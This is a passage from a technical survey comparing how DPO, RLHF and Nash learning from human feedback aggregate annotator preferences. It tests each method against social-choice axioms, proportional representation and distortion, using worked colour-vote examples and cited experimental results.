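Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss that can account for the part of the reward the policy cannot express. In their language-model experiments, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

It is less clear how much this matters for large models. Holliday and colleagues tested the exact rule only on CoVal profiles where it predicts that the votes move at least one percentage point of probability. When they trained a separate small set of added weights for each of these profiles, the policies matched the rule very closely. When they trained one set for Qwen2.5 on all 154 of its profiles together, the policies deviated more from the rule, most of all on prompts where the votes should have moved the policy a long way. Real post-training covers many more prompts, so the exact rule is best treated as a description of how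 DPO combines votes on one prompt without interference from others.

Reward-based training does not reliably reach the shared optimum either. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so the difference must come from the optimization. A gap between a DPO model and an RLHF model is therefore weak evidence about how either method aggregates votes.

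### What an auditor can test

An auditor of a DPO model could test the implicit reward, the lift, or the probabilities. The implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the lift, so these two always give the same ranking, and anyone who knows β can convert one into the other. The auditor therefore has two distinct things to test, the probabilities and either the implicit reward or the lift.

| | What the auditor needs | Best use |
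|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Both models and β | Comparing gaps with a reward fitted to the same votes |
| Lift | Both models | Checking which responses training favoured |
| Probabilities | The trained model | Checking what users receive |

To compute the implicit reward of any text, the auditor runs the trained model and the reference model on it, adds up the token log-probabilities under each, subtracts the reference model's total from the trained model's, and multiplies the result by β. If the developer releases only the trained model, the auditor can compute its probabilities but not the implicit reward. A different reference model is no substitute, because differences between its probabilities and those of the original reference model would appear to be effects of training.

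Even the right reference model may already reflect some of the votes. For one dialogue dataset, Rafailov and colleagues did not have the model that wrote the responses, so they fine-tuned another model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference. The lift from DPO then excludes whatever the model learned from the votes during that fine-tuning.

The ranking of implicit rewards is enough to test unanimity and majority consistency, but not to detect the failure of positive involvement, since the colours stay in the order Red, Blue, Green when the sixth annotator joins. The failure is visible in the gaps between rewards, where Red's lead over Green shrinks from 1.546 to 1.513 points. This means that Red would become less likely with some reference model, and the probabilities show whether it does with the developer's own.

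Faults are harder to locate with the implicit reward than with a separate reward model. If the implicit reward ranks Green above Red even though every voter prefers Red, the cause could be a restricted model, interference from other prompts, or unfinished training. When the list of candidates is short, an auditor who has the votes can narrow this down by fitting ordinary Bradley–Terry strengths, which takes almost no computing power. The fault is in the aggregation rule if those strengths also break the axiom, and in the training of the language model if only the implicit reward does.

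## Nash learning from human feedback: a policy with no reward behind it

RLHF and DPO reduce the votes on each response to a single number, which loses information when majorities form a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the colours Red, Blue, Green; Blue, Green, Red; and Green, Red, Blue. Red beats Blue, Blue beats Green and Green beats Red, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three colours the same reward, so it predicts an even split for every pair. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) cites this weakness of single scores as a reason for the shift towards Nash learning. NLHF's preference model makes a separate prediction for each pair, so it can learn the two-to-one majorities.

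### The game and its solution

In the NLHF game, a policy's payoff is its chance of winning a comparison, adjusted by a KL penalty for each player. Munos and colleagues define the adjustment for individual responses. If π answers y and its opponent π′ answers y′, the payoff to π is

P(y ≻ y′) − τ log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + τ log(π′(y′)/ρ(y′)).

A response that π makes ten times as likely as ρ does therefore carries a handicap of τ log 10, or about 0.023 at τ = 0.01. Averaging these handicaps over each policy's responses gives the two KL penalties. Munos and colleagues use the penalty for much the same reason as in RLHF, and also to keep the policy close to one known to be safe.

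The best reply to a fixed opponent maximizes its average chance of winning minus τ times its KL divergence from ρ. This is the RLHF objective with y's chance of beating the opponent as the reward, so the best reply has the same form as the RLHF policy. The equilibrium policy is the best reply to itself, which gives the earlier formula π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

It is convenient to write this with margins. Let m(x,y) now be the *share* of annotators who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x, so that it runs from −1 to 1. Let m(y,π) be the average margin of y over a response drawn from π. A win probability is (1 + margin)/2, and the constant part cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, which leaves

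**π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(m(y,π)/(2τ)).**

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve for it. The equation has exactly one solution for each profile, ρ and τ > 0.

For the colour vote, Red's margin over Green is 1, and Blue's margin over each of the others is 0.2. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the solution is about 64% Blue, 31% Red and 5% Green. To check it, compute the average margins against this policy:

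- Blue: 0.2 × (0.306 + 0.051) ≈ 0.071
- Red: −0.2 × 0.643 + 0.051 ≈ −0.078
- Green: −0.2 × 0.643 − 0.306 ≈ −0.434

Multiplying by 1/(2τ) = 5 and exponentiating gives 1.43, 0.68 and 0.11, which rescale to the same percentages. DPO with a uniform reference puts Red first at every β, whereas NLHF puts Blue first at τ = 0.1 but not at every τ.

| τ | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
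| 0.1 | 64.3% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| 1/8 | 58.8% | 34.5% | 6.7% |
| 3/8 | 41.2% | 40.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 37.2% | 27.0% |

Blue's average margin minus Red's is 0.2 − π(Green), so Blue leads exactly when the policy answers Green less than 20% of the time. The weighted Borda score had the same threshold, but it applied to Green's share of the sampled comparisons. NLHF scores each response against the policy's own answers. When τ is large, those answers still resemble ρ, and Red's score benefits from beating Green. Below τ ≈ 0.43, Green is too rare for that benefit to outweigh Blue's majority over Red.

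### Nothing to rank but the policy

An auditor can compute the implicit reward τ log(π(y)/ρ(y)) for a model trained with NLHF, as for one trained with DPO. Under NLHF, it equals, up to a constant, the probability that y beats a response drawn from the policy. The votes alone determine the order of the implicit rewards under DPO, but not under NLHF. With the same five ballots and the same uniform reference, Blue's implicit reward under NLHF is higher than Red's at τ = 0.1 but lower at τ = 1. Checking this order against an axiom therefore tests how one particular policy changed each response's probability relative to the reference.

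The preference model does not supply a ranking either. If it has learned the three-way cycle correctly, it predicts that Red is preferred to Blue, Blue to Green and Green to Red. One can test those predictions for accuracy, but not against axioms that apply only to rankings.

### As τ approaches zero

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that without the KL penalty, the solutions of the NLHF game are maximal lotteries. Holliday and colleagues extended this to small penalties by showing that as τ shrinks to zero, any limit of the NLHF policies is a maximal lottery, as long as ρ gives every response some probability.

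The proof takes one inequality. At equilibrium, an opponent cannot gain by switching to another policy ν, so the expected margin of π over ν is at least

2τ (KL(π‖ρ) − KL(ν‖ρ)).

This bound goes to zero as τ does, so in the limit no ν beats the policy. If the votes allow several maximal lotteries, the same inequality shows that the limit is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model ρ.

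The inequality also shows that how small τ has to be depends on the reference model. A model that always answers y can beat the NLHF policy by an expected margin of at most 2τ log(1/ρ(y)). With three equally likely colours and τ = 0.01, that limit is 0.022, so no colour can win more than about 51% of its comparisons with the policy. But one of the CoVal responses had a reference probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which raises the limit to 0.45. That response could win 73% of its comparisons with the policy and still be almost absent from it.

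### When moving a response up makes it less likely

Maximal lotteries can violate monotonicity when majorities form a cycle, and NLHF has the same problem at small τ. In the earlier example with five annotators, each colour beat one other colour by three votes to two, and NLHF with a uniform reference gave each colour a third of the probability at every τ. One annotator then moved Red from second place to first, above Blue. The table shows the resulting policy.

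| τ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 22% | 18% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 15% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 17% | 44% |

The extra vote helps Red against Blue, so the policy answers Blue less often. This helps Green, which loses to Blue. Green beats Red, so a policy that answers Green more often is a harder opponent for Red. The direct benefit to Red is larger than this indirect harm at τ = 0.1 and slightly smaller at τ = 0.05.

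Holliday and colleagues show that NLHF satisfies monotonicity for every profile and every reference model if and only if τ ≥ 3/8. If every annotator ranks all the responses, with or without ties, the threshold drops to 1/8.

Both numbers come out of the case with three responses. Suppose x gains a little against y, y does well against z, and z does well against x. Add up the margins around the circle:

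D = m(x,y) + m(y,z) + m(z,x).

For a very small gain, Holliday and colleagues' formula for the change in x's probability reduces to a simple test. The probability of x falls exactly when

D × π(x) × π(z) > 2τ.

Two probabilities that sum to at most one have a product of at most 1/4. The largest possible D depends on how people vote. If each annotator ranks all three responses, each ranking agrees with one or two of the three steps around the circle, since agreeing with all three or none would be a cycle. Each ranking therefore contributes −1 or 1, so D cannot exceed 1. The left side is then at most 1/4, and x can fall only if τ is below 1/8. If different annotators judge different pairs, every step can be unanimous, so D can reach 3 and the limit on τ rises to 3/8.

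Holliday and colleagues prove that these thresholds are also sufficient with any number of responses. This takes much more work, because one vote then changes many probabilities at once. They also supply computer-checked versions of their proofs.

The second case fits ordinary preference data better, since annotators usually compare two responses at a time and rarely rank a whole list. So for most training sets the guarantee starts at 3/8. But both thresholds are for the worst case, in which x and z each have nearly half the probability and y has almost none. In the table, τ = 0.1 was enough.

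In their experiments, Munos and colleagues tried much smaller values of τ: 0.02, 0.01, 0.008 and 0.005. They reported results for 0.008, about a sixteenth of the lower threshold.

Violations at such values can be large on real ballots. For one CoVal prompt, Qwen2.5-7B as the reference gives response *b* a probability of about 0.96 and response *d* about 0.04. NLHF training at τ = 0.01 would raise *d* to 0.594, but only to 0.448 if one annotator moved *d* up and all else stayed the same. Large violations can also occur with a uniform reference. On another prompt with such a reference, a single upward move lowers a response's probability from 0.729 to 0.533.

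### Adding a voter can backfire at any τ

Holliday and colleagues prove that the involvement axioms fail for every value of τ. Adding an annotator who ranks a response first can lower the probability that the policy produces it, and adding one who ranks it last can raise that probability.

The first failure can occur even when everyone agrees on the best response. Suppose four annotators rank Red, Blue, Green, and a fifth joins who ranks Red, Green, Blue. All five rank Red first, so the fifth annotator changes only the margin of Blue over Green, from 1 to 0.6. Yet Red's probability falls for every τ and every reference model that gives all three colours some probability. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.5, it falls from 58.1% to 57.8%.

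To see why, consider what Blue's wins over Green do to the two of them. They hurt Green and help Blue, but Blue is the more common answer, so Green meets Blue more often than Blue meets Green. The harm to Green therefore outweighs the help to Blue, and the pair as a whole loses ground to Red. The fifth annotator weakens those wins, and the pair recovers slightly. (The effect has the same sign when ρ makes Green the more common of the two, although the explanation is then less direct.)

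A similar example shows the second failure. Two annotators rank Red last and disagree about Blue and Green. Adding a third annotator, who also ranks Red last and breaks the tie between Blue and Green, makes Red slightly more likely.

Monotonicity holds at τ = 0.5, but the axiom about adding a newcomer fails. As with DPO, this is because a newcomer also has an opinion about Blue and Green. Under NLHF, that opinion affects Red through the mix of opponents.

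The effect is tiny in these toy examples, but it can be larger. On a CoVal profile with a uniform reference and τ = 0.01, adding a sixth annotator who ranks response *a* first lowers *a*'s probability from 0.235 to 0.038. On another profile, adding an annotator who ranks *a* last raises *a*'s probability from 0.038 to 0.215.

### Does regularization repair the rule?

The monotonicity theorem suggests that a stronger KL penalty makes NLHF better behaved. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) reaches a similar but broader conclusion. It compares the Borda rule, which it treats as equivalent to standard RLHF, with the *von Neumann winner*, another name for the maximal lottery. It proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while the Borda rule violates key axioms even when regularized. The paper considers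 this a principled reason to prefer methods like NLHF to standard RLHF.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties of the KL-regularized equilibrium: population consistency, independence of irrelevant alternatives, a Pareto condition adapted to regularization, and approximate strategy-proofness. It credits these results to Ezgi Korkmaz, whose paper it cites from the same conference under a slightly different title; it is probably the same work. It adds that the guarantees depend on the choice of regularizer. It defines population consistency only for maximal lotteries and does not define the other three properties. Those three could be defined in several ways, so it is worth working out which versions can be true.

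**Population consistency** holds in its usual form when annotators rank all the responses. If two groups yield the same policy π with the same ρ and τ, then π satisfies the equilibrium equation for both sets of margins. The pooled margins are an average of the two sets, so π satisfies the equation for them too. The argument also works without regularization, as expected, since maximal lotteries have this property. DPO satisfies the axiom too, so it is no reason to prefer either method over the other. If the same rewards maximize the likelihood of each group's votes, they maximize the likelihood of all the votes together.

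**Pareto optimality** gets harder to satisfy with regularization. A maximal lottery gives Green zero probability in the colour vote, and NLHF never does at a positive τ. A weaker version does hold. If every annotator ranks all the responses and prefers a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every third response, and

(π(a)/ρ(a)) / (π(b)/ρ(b)) ≥ exp((π(a) + π(b))/(2τ)).

So training never favours b over a, but this guarantee is weak when both responses are rare. At τ = 0.01, Blue has nearly all the probability, and the unanimous preference for Red over Green raises Red's lift above Green's by less than 1%. This does little harm, since users almost never see either colour, but it means that a consensus about two responses barely affects the NLHF policy when both lose to another response.

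**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** fails in both senses applied earlier to the RLHF policy. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example for maximal lotteries. Two of three voters prefer a to b, so b has probability zero. A third option, c, then joins. It loses to b and beats a, each by two votes to one. All three options now have probability 1/3, so b has become more likely. The KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, b rises from 16% to 33%. At any τ, the odds of a against b fall from exp(1/(6τ)) to 1, although no voter has changed their mind about those two.

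One version of the result does hold for whole policies. Whether π beats ν in the regularized game depends only on ρ, τ and the votes between responses that the two policies produce. If this is the intended meaning, the result is correct, but it would also be correct at τ = 0.

**Strategy-proofness** holds only approximately, and regularization makes a real difference here. Exact strategy-proofness would require that swapping Blue and Green on one ballot leave Red's probability unchanged. In the involvement example, the swap changes it because Red's probability depends on Blue's margin over Green.

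The approximate version depends mainly on how far one ballot can move the policy. Without regularization, one ballot can reverse the policy completely. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two options and a margin close to zero, where a tiny change in the votes switches the maximal lottery from always choosing one option to always choosing the other. If 101 annotators split 51 to 50 for Red over Blue, changing one vote from Red to Blue is enough. At τ = 0.01 with a uniform reference, the same change lowers Red's probability only from 62% to 38%.

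Ma and colleagues prove that a regularized equilibrium changes by no more than the change in the payoffs divided by the strength of the regularizer. By the same argument, with a KL penalty of strength τ and n complete rankings, changing one ballot moves at most 1/(2τn) of the probability from some responses to others. An annotator whose utilities are between 0 and 1 can gain at most that much by lying. With 10,000 annotators and τ = 0.01, the limit is half a percentage point. With CoVal's 17 or so annotators and the same τ, the limit exceeds 1 and so is no guarantee, but at τ = 1/8 it is about 24 percentage points.

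DPO has no comparable limit. If the number of annotators who prefer a challenger to the default rises from n − 2 to n − 1, the challenger's strength relative to the default roughly doubles, however large n is. If the reference model makes the contest close, this one ballot raises the challenger's probability from 41% to 59% at β = 1, and from about 3% to 97% at β = 0.1.

NLHF is also less sensitive to clones. When Red and Blue are the only options and each has half the reference probability, Blue gets 73% under NLHF at τ = 0.1 and 98% under DPO at β = 0.1. If Green is then added and takes half of Red's reference probability, Blue rises to 76% under NLHF but drops to 9% under DPO, because adding Green makes Red the Borda winner. This supports the ICML paper's preference for the von Neumann winner, even when both methods have a KL penalty.

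Holliday and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, mostly because they test different properties. DPO passes monotonicity at every β, while NLHF passes only at large τ. Both fail involvement. DPO, unlike NLHF, also gives the same result when two training stages are swapped. The two papers also define a regularized Borda rule differently. Holliday and colleagues' proportional Borda satisfies monotonicity, involvement and commutativity, so whether "Borda" fails key axioms depends on which axioms one counts as key.

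Regularization partly repairs NLHF and partly just makes the axioms easier to pass. It is a repair because the policy becomes unique and no longer changes abruptly when one vote changes, at values of τ where the majority still decides the outcome. But the same limit on one ballot's influence applies to honest and dishonest ballots alike, and any rule that depends less on the votes is harder to manipulate.

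Monotonicity is closer to the second description, at least with realistic reference models. NLHF can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). This is about 3,000 at τ = 1/8, where the guarantee for complete rankings begins, and about 14 at τ = 3/8. For three colours with a uniform reference, the votes still raise Blue from 33% to 59% at τ = 1/8. But in the CoVal example where *d* fell from 0.594 to 0.448, the reference model gave another candidate a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so at τ = 1/8 even unanimous support could not raise its probability above one in a million. A developer who wants both monotonicity and votes that affect the policy would have to start from a flatter reference distribution, for instance by comparing a few distinct answers instead of exact texts.

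## Proportional representation and welfare

If 40% of annotators want the answer Red, a developer might want the model to give that answer about 40% of the time. Another might want the answers that benefit users most on average. Both aims depend on how often the model gives each response. A ranking of responses doesn't specify those frequencies, so these criteria apply only to the policy.

### Giving each group its share

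Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group annotators by their favourite response. Write w(y) for the share of annotators who rank y first, which is 2/5 for Red and 3/5 for Blue in the colour vote. *Population-proportional alignment* requires that, for every response y,

π(y) ≥ α w(y),

where α may depend on the profile but must be above zero. When α is 1, every group gets exactly its share, as under random dictatorship.

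Their second axiom, *population-bounded manipulability*, limits what a group can gain by lying together. If a group with share w misreports its preferences, the probability of its favourite must be at most γw + (1 − γ), for some fixed γ above zero. Only a group that includes everyone can therefore make its favourite certain. Unlike strategy-proofness, this axiom lets an individual gain something by lying.

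RLHF and NLHF fail both axioms when there is no KL penalty. In the colour vote, RLHF always answers Red, so the Blue group gets no representation. The Red group makes up two fifths of the annotators and gets its preferred answer every time, even though its members report their preferences truthfully. NLHF always answers Blue, which leaves the Red group unrepresented.

With a KL penalty, the first axiom is too easy to pass, because every response keeps some probability and α is therefore positive. The largest α that a policy achieves, which is its smallest ratio of π(y) to w(y), is more informative. With a uniform reference, RLHF gives Blue 38% at β = 1, so this largest α is 0.63. At β = 0.1, it drops to 0.075.

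### Estimating the shares from pairwise votes

A developer who has only pairwise totals cannot always work out the first-choice shares. Compare these two groups of five annotators:

- Two rank Red, Green, Blue, and three rank Blue, Green, Red.
- Two rank Green, Red, Blue, two rank Blue, Red, Green, and one ranks Blue, Green, Red.

In both groups, Blue beats every other colour 3 to 2 and Green beats Red 3 to 2. But 40% of the first group rank Red first, while nobody in the second group does, so no method that uses only the pairwise totals can follow random dictatorship in both cases.

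The totals do give an upper bound. Anyone who ranks y first also votes for y in every contest, so w(y) can't exceed the smallest vote share that y gets in any contest. Call this bound u(y). Kim and colleagues propose the policy

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z).

Since u(y) is at least w(y), this policy achieves an α of at least 1/Σ u(z), which the developer can compute from the votes. In the original colour vote, the bounds are 0.4 for Red, 0.6 for Blue and 0 for Green. They sum to one, so the policy gives each group exactly its share. For the two ambiguous groups, the bounds are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy is 29% Red, 43% Blue and 29% Green, with α at least 0.71. The guarantee is weaker for long lists of candidates. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise data can guarantee an α above 2/M for every profile of M responses.

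Their policy satisfies monotonicity, ex post efficiency, and the manipulation axiom with γ = 1/2, but it is sensitive to clones. Red and Green are clones in the first ambiguous group, and together they get 57% of the probability although only 40% of the annotators rank either of them first. Without Green, Red would get 40%.

Proportionality also rules out Condorcet consistency, which would require the model to always answer Blue, leaving the Red group with nothing. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise, with π(y) proportional to u(y) exp(s u(y)). They call the parameter β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient. In the colour vote, Blue gets 60% at s = 0, 65% at s = 1 and 92% at s = 10. As s grows, the probability of choosing the response with the largest u approaches 1, and that response is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

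They tested this trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, sampling 100,000 comparisons in each run. The baselines had no KL penalty.

| | Wins against a random film | α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional policy, s = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional policy, largest s | 77.8% | 0 |

When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and 0.09 under the new policy at s = 1.

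The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the preferences of 1,000 simulated people over ten colours. At s = 0, the proportional method's α was only 0.088, so at least one colour got less than a tenth of its share, although DPO's α was zero to four decimal places. DPO won 86% of comparisons with the original model, and the proportional method won 62%. On general instructions, with simulated groups who preferred different styles, α was 0.50 for the proportional method and 0.38 for DPO, and their win rates were almost equal. Another language model sorted those answers into groups, which added noise to the measurement.

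### When does the policy reproduce the split?

A related criterion comes from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. A policy has *preference matching* if

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)).

With two responses and a reward model that fits the votes exactly, the distribution proportional to exp(r(y)) equals the annotators' split. The KL-regularized policy is proportional to ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), where ρ is the reference model, so it matches this split when β = 1 and ρ is uniform. At any other β, ρ would have to be proportional to exp(r(y)(1 − 1/β)) to match. The developer would then have to tailor the reference model to votes they have not yet collected.

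The table shows how often the policy answers Blue when Red is the only alternative and 60% of annotators prefer Blue.

| Reference probability of Blue | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

A small β makes the trained policy over-represent the majority's preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, an 80–20 split in preferences becomes a 99.9999% probability of giving the majority's answer.

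A non-uniform reference distorts the split even at β = 1, because the policy's odds are the reference's odds multiplied by the odds implied by the votes. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which the model almost entirely ignores a minority's preferences. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. The bias remains even with a perfect reward model, and replacing the KL penalty with another divergence from the same family does not remove it.

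More annotators wouldn't help either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates error that more data can reduce from error built into the objective. It measures concentration as the chance that two draws give the same answer. That chance is 52% for the annotators' first choices in the colour vote. For the exact RLHF policy with a uniform reference, it is 91% at β = 0.1 and 42% at β = 1, so the objective can make answers either too concentrated or too varied.

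The 42% also shows that preference matching isn't the same as giving each group its share. At β = 1, the policy matches the reward model perfectly and still answers Green, which is nobody's favourite, 11% of the time. Xiao and colleagues' target is the split implied by the reward model rather than the split of annotators' first choices.

### Replacing the KL penalty

To find an objective that produces matching, Xiao and colleagues let the developer maximize Σ π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))] and solve for the function R. At the optimum, r(y) + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. Matching requires r(y) to equal log π(y) plus a constant, so the derivative of πR(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π under the policy is the policy's entropy, so the developer should maximize reward plus entropy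 and leave out ρ.

In practice, this allows the gibberish that ρ normally prevents. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of about 2,344, against about 7 with the KL penalty. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy term only for responses that are reasonably likely under ρ and kept the KL term for the rest. For Llama-2-7B, this cut the average divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Its responses also grew from 108 tokens to 254.

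Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but control its influence separately. They split the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight h and a penalty of weight β on text that ρ finds unlikely. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(β/h) exp(r(y)/h).

Setting h = β gives ordinary RLHF. With h = 1 and β = 0.1, the rewards have the same weight as under preference matching, but the reference policy ρ has less influence. If ρ makes one response a million times as likely as another, this multiplies their ratio in the trained policy by only about four. With the same settings, if ρ gives Green 80% probability in the colour example, the trained policy answers Red 50% of the time, Blue 37% and Green 13%. RLHF at β = 1 would still answer Green half the time.

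This is the DPO policy at a temperature of h/β, applied to whole responses instead of tokens. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with h between β and 1, because quality fell at higher values. They suggest that some exaggeration of the majority can be useful if disagreement is partly error. Raters of their training data disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may be noise. A model that reproduces errors in proportion will give some answers that nobody wanted on reflection, so matching makes most sense where people really want different things.

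NLHF has no general way to make the policy match the split in annotators' votes. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games without a KL penalty whose payoffs can be any function of the pairwise vote shares. Many such functions give Condorcet consistency, but no smooth one guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches the split, even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. The KL penalty helps only with close votes. With two responses, a uniform reference and τ = 1/4, NLHF almost exactly matches a 60–40 split, but turns a 90–10 split into 83–17.

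### Average utility and distortion

Proportionality counts heads and ignores how much each person cares. *Distortion*, a measure from voting theory, compares the average utility of a policy with the best average that anyone could achieve if they knew everyone's utilities. It is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

best achievable average utility / the policy's average utility.

A distortion of 2 means that the policy always achieves at least half of the possible benefit.

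Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person with utilities u chooses x over y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))). Here b, which they call β, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If b is about 4.6, a person has a 1% chance of choosing the worst possible response over the best.

The noise carries information about how strongly people feel. Suppose the two Red-first annotators value Red at 1 and Blue at 0, and the three Blue-first annotators value Blue at 1. If the Blue-first annotators value Red at 0.9, Red has the higher average utility, 0.94 to 0.60. If they value Red at 0.1, Blue leads, 0.60 to 0.46. Without noise, the ballots would be identical in the two cases. But with b = 4.6, a large group with the same mix of preferences would give Red 63% of the votes against Blue in the first case and 41% in the second, because people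 who barely prefer Blue sometimes choose Red.

The results depend on the quantity

D = (b/2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b)),

which is about 2.34 at b = 4.6 and grows roughly like b/2. All the bounds assume unlimited comparisons.

| | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D | at least D |
| NLHF | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | more than D, at most D² | can grow exponentially with b, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

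No method can do better than D in general, because votes underweight strong preferences. Suppose 2.3% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. At b = 4.6, every contest is a tie, although the average utility is 0.023 for a and 0.0098 for each other response. The ties give a method no basis for picking a, so it will rarely do so when there are many responses.

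NLHF achieves D because its policy wins at least half its comparisons with any rival policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Write U for average utility and ℓ for (σ(b) − 1/2)/b. Gölz and colleagues show that

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ b(U(x)/4 − ℓ U(y)).

Averaging this inequality over draws from the NLHF policy π and the best policy π° makes the left side at least zero. Hence U(π°)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. RLHF has no such guarantee against the best policy, because its chosen response only does well against the responses that the developer sampled. The proof therefore has to use the inequality twice, which gives a bound of D², or about 5.5 at b = 4.6.

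D also grows as annotators become more consistent. If they always choose the response they prefer, however slightly, their votes don't show how strong the preference is, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### The fair comparison under a KL limit

Suppose a developer limits the policy's KL divergence from ρ to at most K. The best response overall may be one that ρ almost never produces, so no policy within that limit can produce it often. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare each method with the best policy within the same limit. Otherwise, the score would attribute losses caused by the developer's limit to the aggregation method.

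The limit on distance from ρ has to be fixed in advance. If we instead compared each policy only with policies at least as close to ρ, a method that ignored the votes and returned ρ would get a perfect score, because ρ would be compared only with itself.

For NLHF with the usual penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove that the policy has at least 1/D of the average utility of any policy no further from ρ. The bound holds at every τ, but it means little when τ is very large, because the policy then barely moves from ρ.

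RLHF can do much worse, as in the earlier example where annotators nearly always compare each of a and b with a third response c that ρ almost never produces. Suppose 3.4% of people value b at 1 and the other responses at 0, while the rest value c at 1, a at about 0.22 and b at 0. With a reliability parameter of 4.6, b gets a slightly higher reward than a. If ρ splits nearly all its probability evenly between a and b and the KL limit is log 2, RLHF moves to b, which has an average utility of 0.034, instead of a, which has 0.21.

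The distortion of RLHF and DPO therefore depends heavily on how the developer picks pairs. It can be unlimited, even at a fixed reliability, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. NLHF's guarantee doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, as long as every pair eventually gets enough votes. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about pair selection in Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

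Drawing the pairs from ρ helps somewhat, because annotators then prefer the RLHF policy to ρ at least half the time. The inequality above then implies that the policy's average utility is at least 1/D of ρ's. At D = 2.34, this bound still allows average utility to fall by more than half.

### Choosing between the criteria

The table compares four policies for the colour vote under the two sets of utilities from before, assuming noise-free ballots. The Red-first annotators value Green at 0.5, and the others value it at 0.

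| Policy | α | Probability of Blue | Average utility if the Blue group values Red at 0.9 | Average utility if it values Red at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Red | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Always Blue | 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% Blue, 40% Red | 1 | 60% | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| RLHF, β = 1, uniform reference | 0.63 | 38% | 0.73 | 0.48 |

Only "Always Blue" is Condorcet-consistent, and it loses a third of the possible utility if the Blue group hardly minds Red. The proportional policy doesn't have the highest average utility in either case, because a mixture of responses can't have a higher average utility than the best response in it. The reason to choose proportionality therefore has to be fairness to the minority, or caution when the developer doesn't know the utilities.

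Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) make random dictatorship more practical in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options and assume each person's utility is linear in known features of the options. The model's effect on everyone's welfare then depends only on a single vector, its *impact*. The achievable impacts form a convex set, so the average of the impacts that different people would choose is also achievable, at least in the limit. The developer can therefore train one model that gives each person the same expected utility as drawing a person at random and deploying their ideal model, and the rule remains strategy-proof.

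The same framework lets a developer maximize average utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. Suppose the Blue group values Red at 0.1 and the developer requires an expected utility of at least 0.4 for every annotator. The best policy then answers Blue 60% of the time and Red 40% of the time. If the Blue group values Red at 0.9, the best policy is to always answer Red, which gives everyone at least 0.9. To apply this minimum, the developer needs to know each person's or group's utilities, which pooled, anonymous comparisons don't reveal.

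## How often trained policies break the axioms

One example is enough to prove that a method violates an axiom, but that example may be unlike anything a developer would meet. Holliday and colleagues therefore counted violations on the CoVal ballots, using reference probabilities from the base models Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo. They tested NLHF for monotonicity, involvement and commutativity. DPO provably satisfies monotonicity and commutativity, so they tested it only for involvement.

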